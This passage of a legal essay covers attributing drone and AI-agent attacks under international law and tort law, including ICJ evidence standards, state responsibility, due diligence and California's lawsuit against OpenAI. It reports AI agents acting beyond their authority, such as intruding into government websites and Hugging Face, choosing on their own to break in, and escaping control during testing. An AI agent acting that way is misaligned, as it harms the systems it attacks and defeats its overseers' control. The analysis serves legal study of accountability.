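The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, has no fixed standard of proof. Bills finds that it demands more evidence for graver accusations, an approach that goes back to the Corfu Channel case of 1949. It has required "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide, but in border disputes it tends to choose the most plausible option. Bills thinks this caution partly reflects the court's sensitivity to the interests and reputations of the states that appear before it.

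The ICJ's approach to weighing sources is also useful. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, it treated press reports with caution and gave particular weight to officials' statements against their own government's interests. OpenAI's admission that it owned the wiki agents would have been strong evidence under that approach.

### One missile and one mine

The ICJ's Oil Platforms case shows that even substantial evidence can be insufficient. During the Iran-Iraq War in the 1980s, both countries endangered neutral ships in the Persian Gulf. On 16 October 1987, a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the US flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later, the US Navy attacked two Iranian oil platforms. On 14 April 1988, the American warship Samuel B. Roberts struck a mine, which injured ten sailors. Four days later, the United States attacked two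 more groups of platforms and destroyed two Iranian frigates, among other targets. It described both operations as self-defence.

Iran sued the United States in 1992 under a treaty of friendship and commerce between them. The International Court of Justice (2003) held that the United States had to prove that Iran had attacked it. If the evidence against Iran was insufficient, the American argument failed, so the court did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq was more likely to have fired the missile.

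The United States said Iran had launched the missile from the Fao peninsula, Iraqi territory that Iran had captured. The United States had satellite and aerial images of launch sites there, but the judges found the satellite images too unclear to show that Iran had missile equipment in place. A Kuwaiti officer described seeing the missile fly overhead, but he gave this statement ten years later, and the Arabic version didn't mention the missile's direction. Nobody had recovered fragments of this missile, so an American expert relied on fragments from similar attacks. The United States also cited shipping and defence publications that blamed Iran. The court replied that it didn't know where the publications had got their information, and that many reports may come from a single source. Iran's president had threatened three months earlier to attack the United States, but the court didn't consider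 this enough either.

Iran's behaviour elsewhere in the Gulf was also limited evidence. According to the American Society of International Law, Iran was reportedly responsible for more than a third of about 550 attacks on shipping, so the prior odds that it carried out an attack picked at random are roughly 1 to 2. The odds for a missile strike near Kuwait could be quite different.

The evidence about the mine was stronger. In the days after the explosion, Belgian, Dutch and American crews found other mines nearby. Their Iranian serial numbers were in the same series as those on mines found aboard the Iran Ajr, an Iranian ship the US Navy had boarded the year before. The court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", noting that both sides in the war were laying mines.

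In a separate opinion, Rosalyn Higgins, a judge at the International Court of Justice, objected that the court had never said what standard of proof it was applying, so nobody could tell why the evidence had fallen short. The court had discussed the missile over many paragraphs but the evidence about the mine in only one, although Higgins considered that evidence "on any test rather weighty". Her criticism seems right. For Iran to be innocent, Iraq would have had to lay a mine among Iranian ones or use Iranian mines itself. Both are possible, but a civil court asking only what was more likely would probably have decided that the mine was Iran's.

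The American case might have failed even with better evidence, because the court also found that attacking the platforms was not a necessary response to either incident. The United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, and its forces had hit one of them as a "target of opportunity". The 1988 operation was also out of proportion to a single mine that had damaged a warship without killing anyone.

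The court ruled by 14 votes to 2 that the treaty's exception for essential security interests did not justify the American attacks. But it also rejected Iran's claim for compensation, because it did not find that the attacks had breached the treaty's protection of commerce between the two countries. It dismissed, by 15 votes to 1, an American counterclaim over attacks on shipping, because none of the ships had been travelling or trading between Iran and the United States. The court never decided who had fired the missile or laid the mine.

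Investigators may identify an unmarked drone's model, match its serial numbers to those on other wrecks and find a government with a motive, as they partly did after Abqaiq, and still be unable to prove who launched that drone.

### Matching the evidence to the response

How sure someone needs to be depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let *W* be the cost of acting against the wrong party and *M* the cost of failing to act against the right one. If *p* is the probability that the suspect is responsible, the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*W* and the expected cost of not acting is *pM*. Acting is therefore better when

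*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If acting against an innocent party is as bad as failing to act against a responsible one, the threshold is 50%, the same as in an ordinary civil case. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%, which is close to the criminal standard. If it is only a ninth as bad, as it might be when a website blocks an agent for an hour, the threshold is 10%.

Nobody can measure these costs precisely, and no court or treaty sets a single scale for every response. A reasonable one might look like this:

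| Response | Cost of a mistake | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an agent temporarily | An honest user loses some time | Reasonable suspicion, even well below 50% |
| Suing | The defendant has to pay for lawyers | Enough for a serious case at first, and more than 50% to win |
| Naming a suspect publicly | Lasting damage to a reputation | Well above 50%, including something hard to fake |
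| Imposing sanctions | Lost assets and trade, and perhaps retaliation | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Using force | Deaths, and perhaps a war | Conclusive evidence of who was behind the attack |

Publicly naming a suspect requires stronger evidence than filing a lawsuit, because a court will test the claim before anyone has to pay damages, and the lawsuit may produce more evidence. Shambaugh would have needed subpoenas just to learn whom to accuse. A public accusation can spread without being tested, and people may remember it long after a correction.

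The evidence must also support the specific claim that the response depends on. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 93% chance that an army unit launched a drone and, if it did, an 80% chance that its government ordered the launch. The chance that the government ordered it is then only about 74%. That may justify a diplomatic protest, but hardly an air strike. Even near-certainty doesn't make force lawful, because force must also be necessary and proportionate. Countermeasures, the peaceful but otherwise unlawful steps a state may take in response to another state's wrongdoing, have their own conditions.

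A wrong accusation hurts the innocent party and lets the culprit escape. Axios notes that blaming North Korea for the Olympic attack could have led to sanctions or even war. It would also have rewarded the forgers and encouraged others to copy them.

Doing nothing is also risky, because the culprit may attack again, other potential victims get no warning, and records may disappear. But victims can often protect themselves without accusing anyone, as RubyGems did months before anyone knew whose agents were behind the flood of packages. Such measures give investigators time to collect better evidence.

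### Whether to publish the evidence

If a government accuses someone without publishing its evidence, the public has to take its word. In October 2016, American officials blamed senior members of the Russian government for stealing emails from the Democratic National Committee, but gave no evidence. According to Davis and colleagues, the American government later published some technical details, which experts criticised as inadequate. It said it was withholding more to protect its sources and methods. This is a legitimate reason, since publishing an intercepted call can reveal whose phone an agency is tapping, but a government with a weak case could also use it as an excuse.

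By contrast, when the security company Mandiant accused a unit of the Chinese army in 2013 of stealing data from at least 141 organisations, it published more than 3,000 technical clues and identified three people it thought were involved. China called the accusation groundless and said that anyone can steal a network address. Jeffrey Carr, who ran another security company, argued that Mandiant hadn't ruled out other culprits. Publishing the evidence didn't end the dispute, but it gave critics something specific to check. Similarly, when a Russian company said the Olympic header was forged, other researchers could examine the same files instead of taking its word.

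ORF America, a think tank, wants governments to provide clear evidence when they attribute a cyberattack, and Kaspersky argues for making technical attribution more transparent and accessible. But publishing evidence also helps attackers. Mandiant acknowledged that its clues would become less useful once the hackers knew about them, and a detailed report gives impostors something to copy, as in the library example. Investigators could reduce this problem by withholding one or two distinctive details, which a copycat would probably get wrong, and showing them in confidence to an outside reviewer. Police sometimes withhold details in the same way to test confessions.

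Even a well-supported accusation can do political damage. A joint study by the Carnegie Endowment and a Shanghai research institute describes disagreements over public attribution as a growing obstacle to stable US-China relations. This is a reason to choose the timing and wording of an accusation carefully, but if governments never accused anyone for fear of offending, attackers would have little to worry about.

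### An independent attribution body

Many people distrust accusations from governments, so some have proposed that an independent international body attribute cyberattacks instead. Microsoft suggested one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and paid for a RAND study of the idea. In that study, Davis and colleagues propose a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research organisations around the world. Victims would ask for help, and the consortium would choose which cases to take. A small team would investigate, and other members would try to find faults in its conclusions. The consortium would then publish the evidence and state how confident it was, but it would not punish anyone.

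Governments would not be members of the consortium. The Internet Governance Project (2017), which welcomed the study, summarises the reasons: governments make accusations for political purposes, often rely on secret evidence, and would try to keep the consortium away from their own operations.

A reader replied on the same page that leaving governments out was naive, because only a government can force an unwilling company to hand over records and punish witnesses who lie, and an accusation matters only if somebody with power acts on it. Davis and colleagues accept that some cases need government intelligence, and say the consortium should admit when it can't reach a conclusion. Their examples of credible international investigations are those into the sinking of the South Korean warship Cheonan in 2010 and the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014. But governments led both,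 which supports the reader's objection.

An organization that is independent of governments may still have conflicts of interest. The companies with the best experts may have the suspect as a customer or competitor, and may depend on their own governments' goodwill. Davis and colleagues hope that a sufficiently diverse membership would keep any one interest from dominating.

This conflict would be worse for harm by AI agents, because the AI companies that understand agents best are also the most likely suspects. The consortium couldn't force them to open their logs, so it might have to accept conditions like those OpenAI set for METR. The rule that a victim must ask first would also exclude cases where the victim mistakes an attack for ordinary spam. A body like this could have investigated the DseWiki posts well, which were already public, but a case that depended on a provider's private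 records would still need a court or a regulator.

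## When a state is responsible for an autonomous system

Suppose the police have found the people who launched the drone that hit a substation. A state is responsible for the attack only if the law treats it as the state's own act and it broke one of the state's international obligations. The usual rules for deciding this are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), 59 articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles aren't a treaty, but most of them reflect customary law, which generally binds every state.

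An investigator can treat the articles on attribution as a series of tests. The early ones require evidence of who launched the drone, and the later ones also require evidence of who was behind the launch.

### From soldiers to hired criminals

Under Article 4, a state is responsible for what its organs do. These include the army, police, ministries, courts and even town councils, along with the people who work in them, whatever their rank. If a soldier on duty launched the drone, the victim's government doesn't have to prove that anyone ordered it.

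Article 5 covers people and companies outside the government to whom the law has given some public authority. A private firm that guards a stretch of border might be one. The state is responsible if the firm's patrol drone injures someone on the other side, but not for flights the firm makes to film weddings.

Article 7 rules out the common government defence of blaming a rogue officer. It covers state organs and firms with public authority, as long as they were acting in their official role. The International Law Commission's commentary on the articles (2001) cites a similar wartime rule from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which makes a country responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces".

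Under Article 8, the actions of people with no official position count as the state's if they were acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. A payment together with a message naming a substation would be good evidence of instructions. But Article 7 doesn't apply to these people, so a state that pays criminals to photograph the substation isn't automatically responsible if they decide to blow it up.

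A state can also become responsible for an act afterwards if, under Article 11, it "acknowledges and adopts" the act as its own. After Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Iran responsible for the continuing occupation because the country's leaders had endorsed it and decided to keep it going, although the court did not find that Iran had directed the initial attack. Praise alone, such as a minister calling a drone strike well deserved, isn't enough. If the minister announces that the strike was the government's operation, the state has probably adopted it, even if nobody ever traces the drone.

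A state is not usually responsible for what rebels do. But if a rebel movement becomes the new government, Article 10 makes the state responsible for what the movement did before it took power. Victims of a militia's drones therefore have a reason to preserve the evidence, even if no state is responsible yet.

Once a state is responsible, it must stop any ongoing wrongful act and make full reparation. Reparation can mean restoring what the state damaged, paying compensation or formally admitting the breach.

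### How much control is enough

Article 8 doesn't specify how much control a state must have over a group, and international courts have given two different answers.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set the stricter test of control in its 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States. The United States had armed, trained and financed the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did. To hold it responsible for the contras' violations as well, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they broke the law, not just that the rebels generally depended on American help.

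In 1999, the appeals chamber of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. It had to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia, because that would make the war international and further rules would apply. The chamber required only "overall control", which means that a state helps to plan and supervise a force's operations as well as financing and equipping it. The test doesn't require proof that the state directed a particular attack.

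The ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in the Bosnian Genocide case of 2007. Serbia had paid and supplied the Bosnian Serb army, but the court did not find that Serbia had effective control of the massacre at Srebrenica. It accepted that overall control might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international, but considered it too broad for making a state responsible for a group's crimes. The International Law Commission had noted in 2001 that the Tadić case was about individual guilt, not state responsibility, though it added that the necessary degree of control has to be judged case by case. Rikhof and Cocan (2019), in *Control in International Law*, find control used in several other branches of law, including human rights law and the law of statehood. A lawyer who cites a control test therefore has to check what the court was using it for.

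Suppose a militia attacks a port with drones that a foreign government supplied. The two tests might give these results:

| What the foreign government did | Effective control of the attack? | Overall control of the militia? |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the militia drones and money | No | No |
| Also trained its crews and helped plan its campaign | Probably not | Probably |
| Also directed this attack | Yes | Yes |

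If Iran supplied the weapons that hit Abqaiq and the Houthis launched them, the supply alone would not pass either test. Iran could still be responsible for supplying them, for example if doing so broke an arms embargo, just as the United States was responsible for helping the contras. Article 16 applies when a state helps another government rather than a militia. The helping state is responsible for its help if it knows the circumstances of the unlawful act. According to the commentary, whether it intended to make the act easier also matters.

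#### An agent run by a private company

Suppose that a private company's AI agent steals documents from a foreign ministry. If intelligence officers used the agent through an ordinary customer account, their government is responsible under Article 4 because its own officials operated the agent. If the officers asked the company to get the documents, Article 8 applies. If the company acted for its own reasons, neither article applies, and being based in the government's country isn't enough to make the government responsible. This is why the intrusions by OpenAI's agents into Australian government websites were not acts of the United States, unless there is evidence that American officials directed them.

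The difficult cases involve vague instructions. An official might ask a contractor to find out what another country's ministry is planning, and the contractor might pass the request to an agent, which decides to break in. The official and the contractor can then both deny having asked for a break-in. Under the effective control test, the other country would have to show that the official's state gave instructions or exercised control that covered this operation. The request alone might not prove that, but the case would be stronger if the official knew that the contractor's agents regularly broke into computers.

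The overall control test would not necessarily make this easier to prove. The Tadić chamber designed the test for organised groups with a military structure, and still required specific instructions or later approval for individuals and looser groups. A software company has a hierarchy but no military structure, so it's unclear which standard a court following Tadić would apply.

### When the machine chose the target

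The attribution articles refer to people and to bodies made up of people. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether a state is responsible when a weapon attacks a target that no person chose.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) imagines an army base near a front line, guarded by a defence system that looks for armed people who approach and ignore warnings. One night, villagers carrying machetes for protection run towards the base to escape an armed group and don't respond to the warning lights and loudspeakers. In one version, sentries wrongly confirm that the villagers are hostile, and the commander authorises the system to fire. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without human approval.

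For the autonomous weapons that exist today, Pacholska holds the state responsible through the commander who authorises their use. These weapons "select" targets only in a limited sense, by comparing heat, shape, movement or other signals with patterns that people have defined. Pacholska treats weapons that could change their own rules of operation as a separate, still hypothetical category. Pacholska thinks that if an army ever fielded such a weapon, it might be fairer to treat it as an agent of the state, much like a state organ.

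In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta (2024) reaches the same result from the concept of an "act of state". Gaeta argues that, if this concept is correctly understood, it is "unquestionable" that a state is responsible for what its armed forces' autonomous weapons do, even when they hit something the user never intended. Otherwise, it would be almost impossible to establish that a state had broken the laws of war. Gaeta also argues that the user always carries out the physical act of an unlawful attack. But convicting the user of a war crime also requires proof of their state of mind, so a state can be responsible for an attack for which no soldier is guilty.

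Other scholars would treat the machine itself as an "organ" or "entity" under the 2001 articles. Rohit Gupta's *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) summarises this debate. Jaemin Lee suggests that the two terms could include an AI system to which a state has delegated authority. Samuli Haataja argues that nothing prohibits this reading and that it would be useful.

Gupta replies that the absence of a prohibition isn't a legal basis. The articles identify the people behind an act, and Article 7 makes a state responsible for officials who exceed their orders, not for machines that do. Gupta concludes that treating a machine as a state organ would be new law, and notes that Pacholska admits this. Bérénice Boutin derives the state's responsibility from the commander's decision to deploy the weapon. Gupta criticises this argument for relying on causation, which is not a ground for attribution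 under the articles.

Gupta seems right that existing law doesn't make machines organs of the state. But the objection about causation does little to weaken Pacholska's or Gaeta's position, because an official launches the weapon. A state can't escape responsibility for a missile that strays across a border by showing that nobody aimed it there, and a drone that picks the wrong target is similar. If an army is known to have launched a weapon, the same state would probably be responsible under all these theories except Boutin's. According to Gupta, Boutin would excuse the state when a fully autonomous weapon goes beyond its mandate.

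Showing that the state broke a rule is often harder. The laws of war require armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, but lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake violates that duty. Pacholska cites a 2005 decision by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission as support for the view that intent matters. The army in the example could therefore accept that the shooting was its act and still deny that it broke the law. Armies sometimes pay the families in such cases without admitting responsibility. But Pacholska notes that they do the same after obvious violations, so a payment is weak evidence of what the army thinks the law is.

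An autonomous weapon makes this problem worse if nobody made a decision that a court could examine. The Lieber Institute's July 2026 commentary on drone swarms therefore recommends that legal reviewers identify, before a weapon flies, where human judgement comes into each mode of operation. International law already requires many states to review new weapons, so they could add this step to their existing reviews.

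A state might also plead force majeure, arguing that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it impossible to meet its obligation. Under Article 23, a state can't use this excuse if it contributed to the situation or assumed the risk. A state whose army knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon has probably done both.

All these arguments depend on knowing which state deployed the weapon. If the drone that hit the substation had no markings and nobody has found its crew, it makes no difference whether the drone was an organ, an agent or a tool, because no known state can be held responsible.

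### The mines in the Corfu Channel

A state can sometimes be held responsible for an attack even when no one knows who carried it out. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and 45 sailors died. The British navy had swept the channel in 1944 and checked it in 1945, so ships regarded it as safe. In *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5.

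The court didn't think Albania had laid the mines itself, since nobody had offered evidence that it had and it had only a few launches and motor boats. Britain also alleged that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's help or consent. The court found that Britain hadn't proved such a grave charge, and that the origin of the mines remained "a matter for conjecture".

But the Court concluded from Albania's behaviour and the local geography that Albania must have known about the mines. Albania had watched its waters so closely that one of its coastal batteries had fired towards British cruisers that May. Yet when it learned of the minefield, it protested about the British ships but not about the minelaying, and it did not warn other ships or open an investigation. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the minelayers must have spent at least two hours there. Naval experts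 who visited the site reported that lookouts with binoculars would have seen the minelayers in normal weather.

Albania had a duty to warn the approaching ships and did nothing, so it was responsible for that failure. The court held that the mere presence of the mines on its territory did not make Albania responsible or oblige it to prove its innocence. But a state's control over access to its territory can keep a victim from getting direct proof, so the court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence.

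The case also shows that a state can break the law by collecting evidence, even if the court uses that evidence. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes and cut 22 mines loose. Britain said it wanted to secure them before anyone could remove them. The court used the mines as evidence but unanimously held that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. A government that sends a team across a border to collect drone wreckage could likewise win its case and still have violated the other state's sovereignty.

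### Due diligence

Lawyers now use the term due diligence for a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to other states arising from its territory. A state that did what it reasonably could has not broken this duty, even if the harm happened. What is reasonable depends on what the state knew, how serious the danger was and what means it had.

The kind of evidence that convinced the court in Corfu Channel in 1949 might not exist for a small drone, because someone can launch one from a van in a few minutes and drive away. A large attack is harder to overlook. If the weapons that hit Abqaiq came from Iraq, it would be reasonable to ask how the authorities failed to notice a launch on that scale. But the Iraqi government might have answered that it didn't control the area, and the court's inference in Corfu Channel depended on control.

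A victim can give a state the knowledge that the duty requires by notifying it. If agents have been attacking a hospital for a week from rented servers in another country, the hospital's government can send the host country the addresses, times and logs. The host country can then no longer claim ignorance, and if it could easily have the servers disconnected but does nothing, its failure becomes the basis of a claim. The hospital's government doesn't need to know who operates the agents. Notice works best for harm that continues or recurs, since a warning about a single drone strike arrives too late.

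Several countries may have the duty at once. An agent's operator may live in one, its model provider may be based in another, and the agent may be working from a hijacked server in a third. The country with the server may be able to stop the attack even if it cannot find the operator.

However, the state is responsible only for its own failure, which may reduce what the victim can recover. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the court found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide, even though the genocide wasn't Serbia's own act. But it awarded no compensation for that failure, because nobody had shown with enough certainty that Serbia could have stopped the killing.

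#### The dispute over cyber operations

Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands say it does. Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have doubted that a binding rule for cyber operations exists yet. The second edition of the Tallinn Manual (2017), an influential study by international law experts, supports a duty to act against operations with serious consequences for other states, but does not require governments to monitor their networks for them in advance.

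UN talks have produced 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. One is that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. Supporters of a binding rule can cite this norm as evidence of broad agreement. Sceptics can reply that states would not have made it voluntary if they had thought the law already required it.

The talks that ended in 2025 did not settle this. Digital Watch describes considerable debate over how the final report should reflect discussions of international law and state responsibility, and reports that the result disappointed many delegations. A permanent body called the Global Mechanism was due to take over by March 2026, according to CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report*.

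Gupta would use due diligence to deal with rogue autonomous systems, but admits two weaknesses. A state can plead that it did its best and that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do. The established rule on cross-border harm mainly concerns physical consequences, so it may not cover stolen data or a website that stops working. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI might have filled part of this gap, but it makes exceptions for national security and defence.

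States may also resist a binding duty for a less principled reason. Breaking a legal obligation may entitle the victim to take countermeasures, even if nobody ever identifies the attacker, while breaking a voluntary norm gives the victim no such right.

### Acting against the wrong state

Countermeasures allow a victim state to suspend some of its own obligations towards the state that wronged it. For example, it could suspend a trade agreement or freeze assets that the law would normally protect. The aim must be to get the other state to stop the violation or make reparation, not to punish it. Before acting, the victim must ask the other state to meet its obligations, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent measures to preserve its rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, easy to reverse. They can't involve force or violate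 fundamental human rights.

Suppose a government blames a neighbour for a drone attack on its substation and freezes the neighbour's assets, and new evidence later shows that somebody else launched the drone. The freeze was unlawful from the start, because Article 49 allows countermeasures only against a state "which is responsible", and a reasonable belief that it was responsible isn't enough. A successful false flag attack can therefore lead its victim to break the law. The government would owe reparation, and the neighbour could take countermeasures of its own.

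This risk is greatest when the wrongful act is over and there is no hurry to respond. A government that is still unsure can choose retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful responses such as expelling diplomats or ending voluntary aid. These can do political damage if the accusation is false, but they are lawful even if the government can't prove it.

In an emergency, a state may be able to plead necessity under Article 25. For example, a foreign server might be directing an attack on a country's power grid without anyone knowing who controls it. The country could disable the server, which would normally violate the other state's sovereignty, if it had no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. It wouldn't have to show that the other state did anything wrong. But the plea fails if the country helped to cause the emergency, or if disabling the server would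 seriously harm an essential interest of the other state, for example by shutting down its hospitals. Even if the plea succeeds, the country might have to pay for the damage. Because the danger must be imminent, necessity can justify stopping an attack but not responding to one that has ended.

### Markings, camouflage and perfidy

A military doesn't necessarily break a rule by flying a drone without markings. The 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation requires aircraft on international flights to carry nationality and registration marks, but it exempts military aircraft. The convention does require military aircraft to get permission before flying over another country, so a secret flight is unlawful with or without markings.

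The law is less clear in wartime. The 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare would have required military aircraft to show their nationality and military character, but they never became a binding treaty. Many military lawyers nevertheless accept that only marked military aircraft may carry out attacks, and a 2009 manual by a Harvard-based expert group applies this rule to uncrewed aircraft. It is doubtful whether the rule covers a small drone that explodes on its target, because such a drone works much like a missile, and missiles don't need national markings.

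The 1977 protocol permits camouflage as a ruse of war, along with decoys and misinformation, so an army may paint a drone grey or shape it like a bird. It prohibits perfidy, which means pretending to have legal protection, for example as a civilian or a medical worker, and exploiting the enemy's respect for that protection to kill, injure or capture them. A drone that approaches soldiers disguised as an air ambulance and then attacks them would be a clear case.

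The protocol's ban on perfidy doesn't cover damage to property. If a drone disguised as a civilian delivery aircraft destroys an empty substation, that isn't perfidy under this rule, though the attack may be unlawful for other reasons. Misusing the red cross emblem is unlawful even if nobody gets hurt.

The protocol also forbids armies from using the flags, emblems or uniforms of neutral countries, or the enemy's during an attack. An army that painted a neutral country's insignia on a drone to frame that country would break the law. But these rules apply only during armed conflict and make some exceptions for espionage and naval warfare. They also don't cover most of the clues that investigators use. For instance, the header that somebody copied into Olympic Destroyer to implicate North Korea wasn't a flag or an emblem, and the attack took place in peacetime.

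### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. They decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. In 2022, their expert group affirmed that the ordinary law of state responsibility applies to these weapons.

In 2023, the members asked the experts to draft elements of a possible agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a version from December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. On 4 September 2026, the experts adopted their final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. They had not agreed to be bound by it. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate called the elements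 "a significant achievement" and a solid basis for further work under a mandate that a review conference would set.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to begin negotiations based on the experts' text. Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed such negotiations for the review conference in Geneva that November. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had also wanted negotiations to begin in 2026.

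The conference ended on 21 November without launching them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had supported binding rules, while Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings were also cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

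A treaty could make responsibility easier to establish once investigators have identified the state, for example by requiring a human decision at a particular stage or records of each attack. It would help less in identifying who launched an unmarked drone, because a government that denies launching it is unlikely to hand over the records. It also probably wouldn't apply to an AI agent that breaks into computers, since the treaty talks concern weapons that attack physical targets.

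Some observers and former officers want willing states to negotiate outside the convention, where no single country could stop them. Governments banned anti-personnel landmines this way in 1997. More than 160 countries joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never did.

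## Who pays when the operator is never found

Suppose an unidentified AI agent breaks into a family's smart thermostat in January and turns off the heating. The pipes freeze and burst, and the water does $100,000 of damage. The police never learn who ran the agent, and nobody can say which state, if any, failed in its duty of due diligence.

The family can still look for money elsewhere, but each possible source requires them to know something different:

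| Who might pay | What the family needs to know | Position for AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer, model provider, platform or seller | Which product or service failed, and how | Existing law applies, and new EU rules start on 9 December |
| All the firms that might have supplied the agent's model | Which firms those are, and their market shares | Only a precedent, from a drug case |
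| A compensation fund | That an AI agent caused the damage | Only a precedent, mainly from road accidents |
| The agent itself | Where it keeps its money | Courts can already freeze assets, but legal personhood is a proposal |

### Negligence and strict liability

To win a negligence claim, the family must show that a company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused a kind of damage the law compensates. They might succeed against the thermostat's manufacturer if it gave every device the same password.

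A claim against the agent's model provider would be harder. The family would have to identify the provider, show that it should have noticed the misuse, and show that stopping the agent would have prevented the flood. If the operator could have switched to another company's model within minutes, the provider's carelessness may have made no difference.

A company can be negligent even if somebody else caused the harm on purpose, but courts usually ask whether it could have foreseen that kind of misuse. A provider that ignored three complaints about an account is therefore in a much worse position than one that received none. In the United States, a platform may have extra protection under Section 230, a 1996 law that generally stops people from suing a website over what somebody else posted there. Lawyers disagree about whether it also protects an AI company when its own model wrote the words.

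Under strict liability, the family doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts have long applied it to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and to manufacturers of defective products. In a product case, the family must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Such a claim often fails when the product did what its user wanted. A drone that flies into a substation as its pilot intended is not defective, so its maker would normally owe nothing. The same reasoning would normally protect the maker of an AI model that follows a malicious operator's instructions, unless a court decides that the lack of safeguards was a defect.

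The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed treating the training and deployment of the most advanced AI systems as an unusually dangerous activity. The family would then not have to prove a defect but would still need to know whose model it was.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A defendant like the operator of MJ Rathbun can't escape a claim just by saying that the agent did it. But AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable, and the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

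AB 316 also works less well when agents from several companies are involved. Srinivasan imagines one company's agent handing work to a second company's agent, which calls a third company's. AB 316 doesn't specify which of the three companies can't use the defense that the AI acted autonomously. The usual rules on defective components don't fit well either, because they assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, but here an agent picks other agents while it works. And courts can't divide the blame among the companies without a record of the messages between the agents.

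Srinivasan wants regulators to require such records and lawmakers to decide who pays. Lawmakers could let the victim claim the full amount from any of the companies, divide it among them by fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. The presumption would help victims of untraced harm most, because they would have to identify only one company. That company might have to pay for the mistakes of agents it never chose, but it could reduce the risk by letting its agent work only with agents it had vetted.

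### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents. The operator is known in this case, but the lawsuit may influence how courts treat companies whose agents do something nobody told them to do. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

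Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards. He also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights a whole community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

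Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them, return money it obtained improperly, and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would be at most $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted a violation for every customer who relied on a misleading statement. For a company as large as OpenAI, the order to change its practices may matter more than the penalties.

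The lawsuit would do little to compensate the organisations the agents attacked. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) says the state is asking the court to restore money people and organisations lost. But California courts generally limit restitution under this law to money the defendant took from the victims. Hugging Face would therefore probably have to bring its own claim for the cost of investigating the attack and repairing its systems.

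*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The comparison could help OpenAI, since courts often consider industry norms when judging whether a company was careful. But if every lab knew about the problem, OpenAI could have foreseen it. In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and the allegations were unproven.

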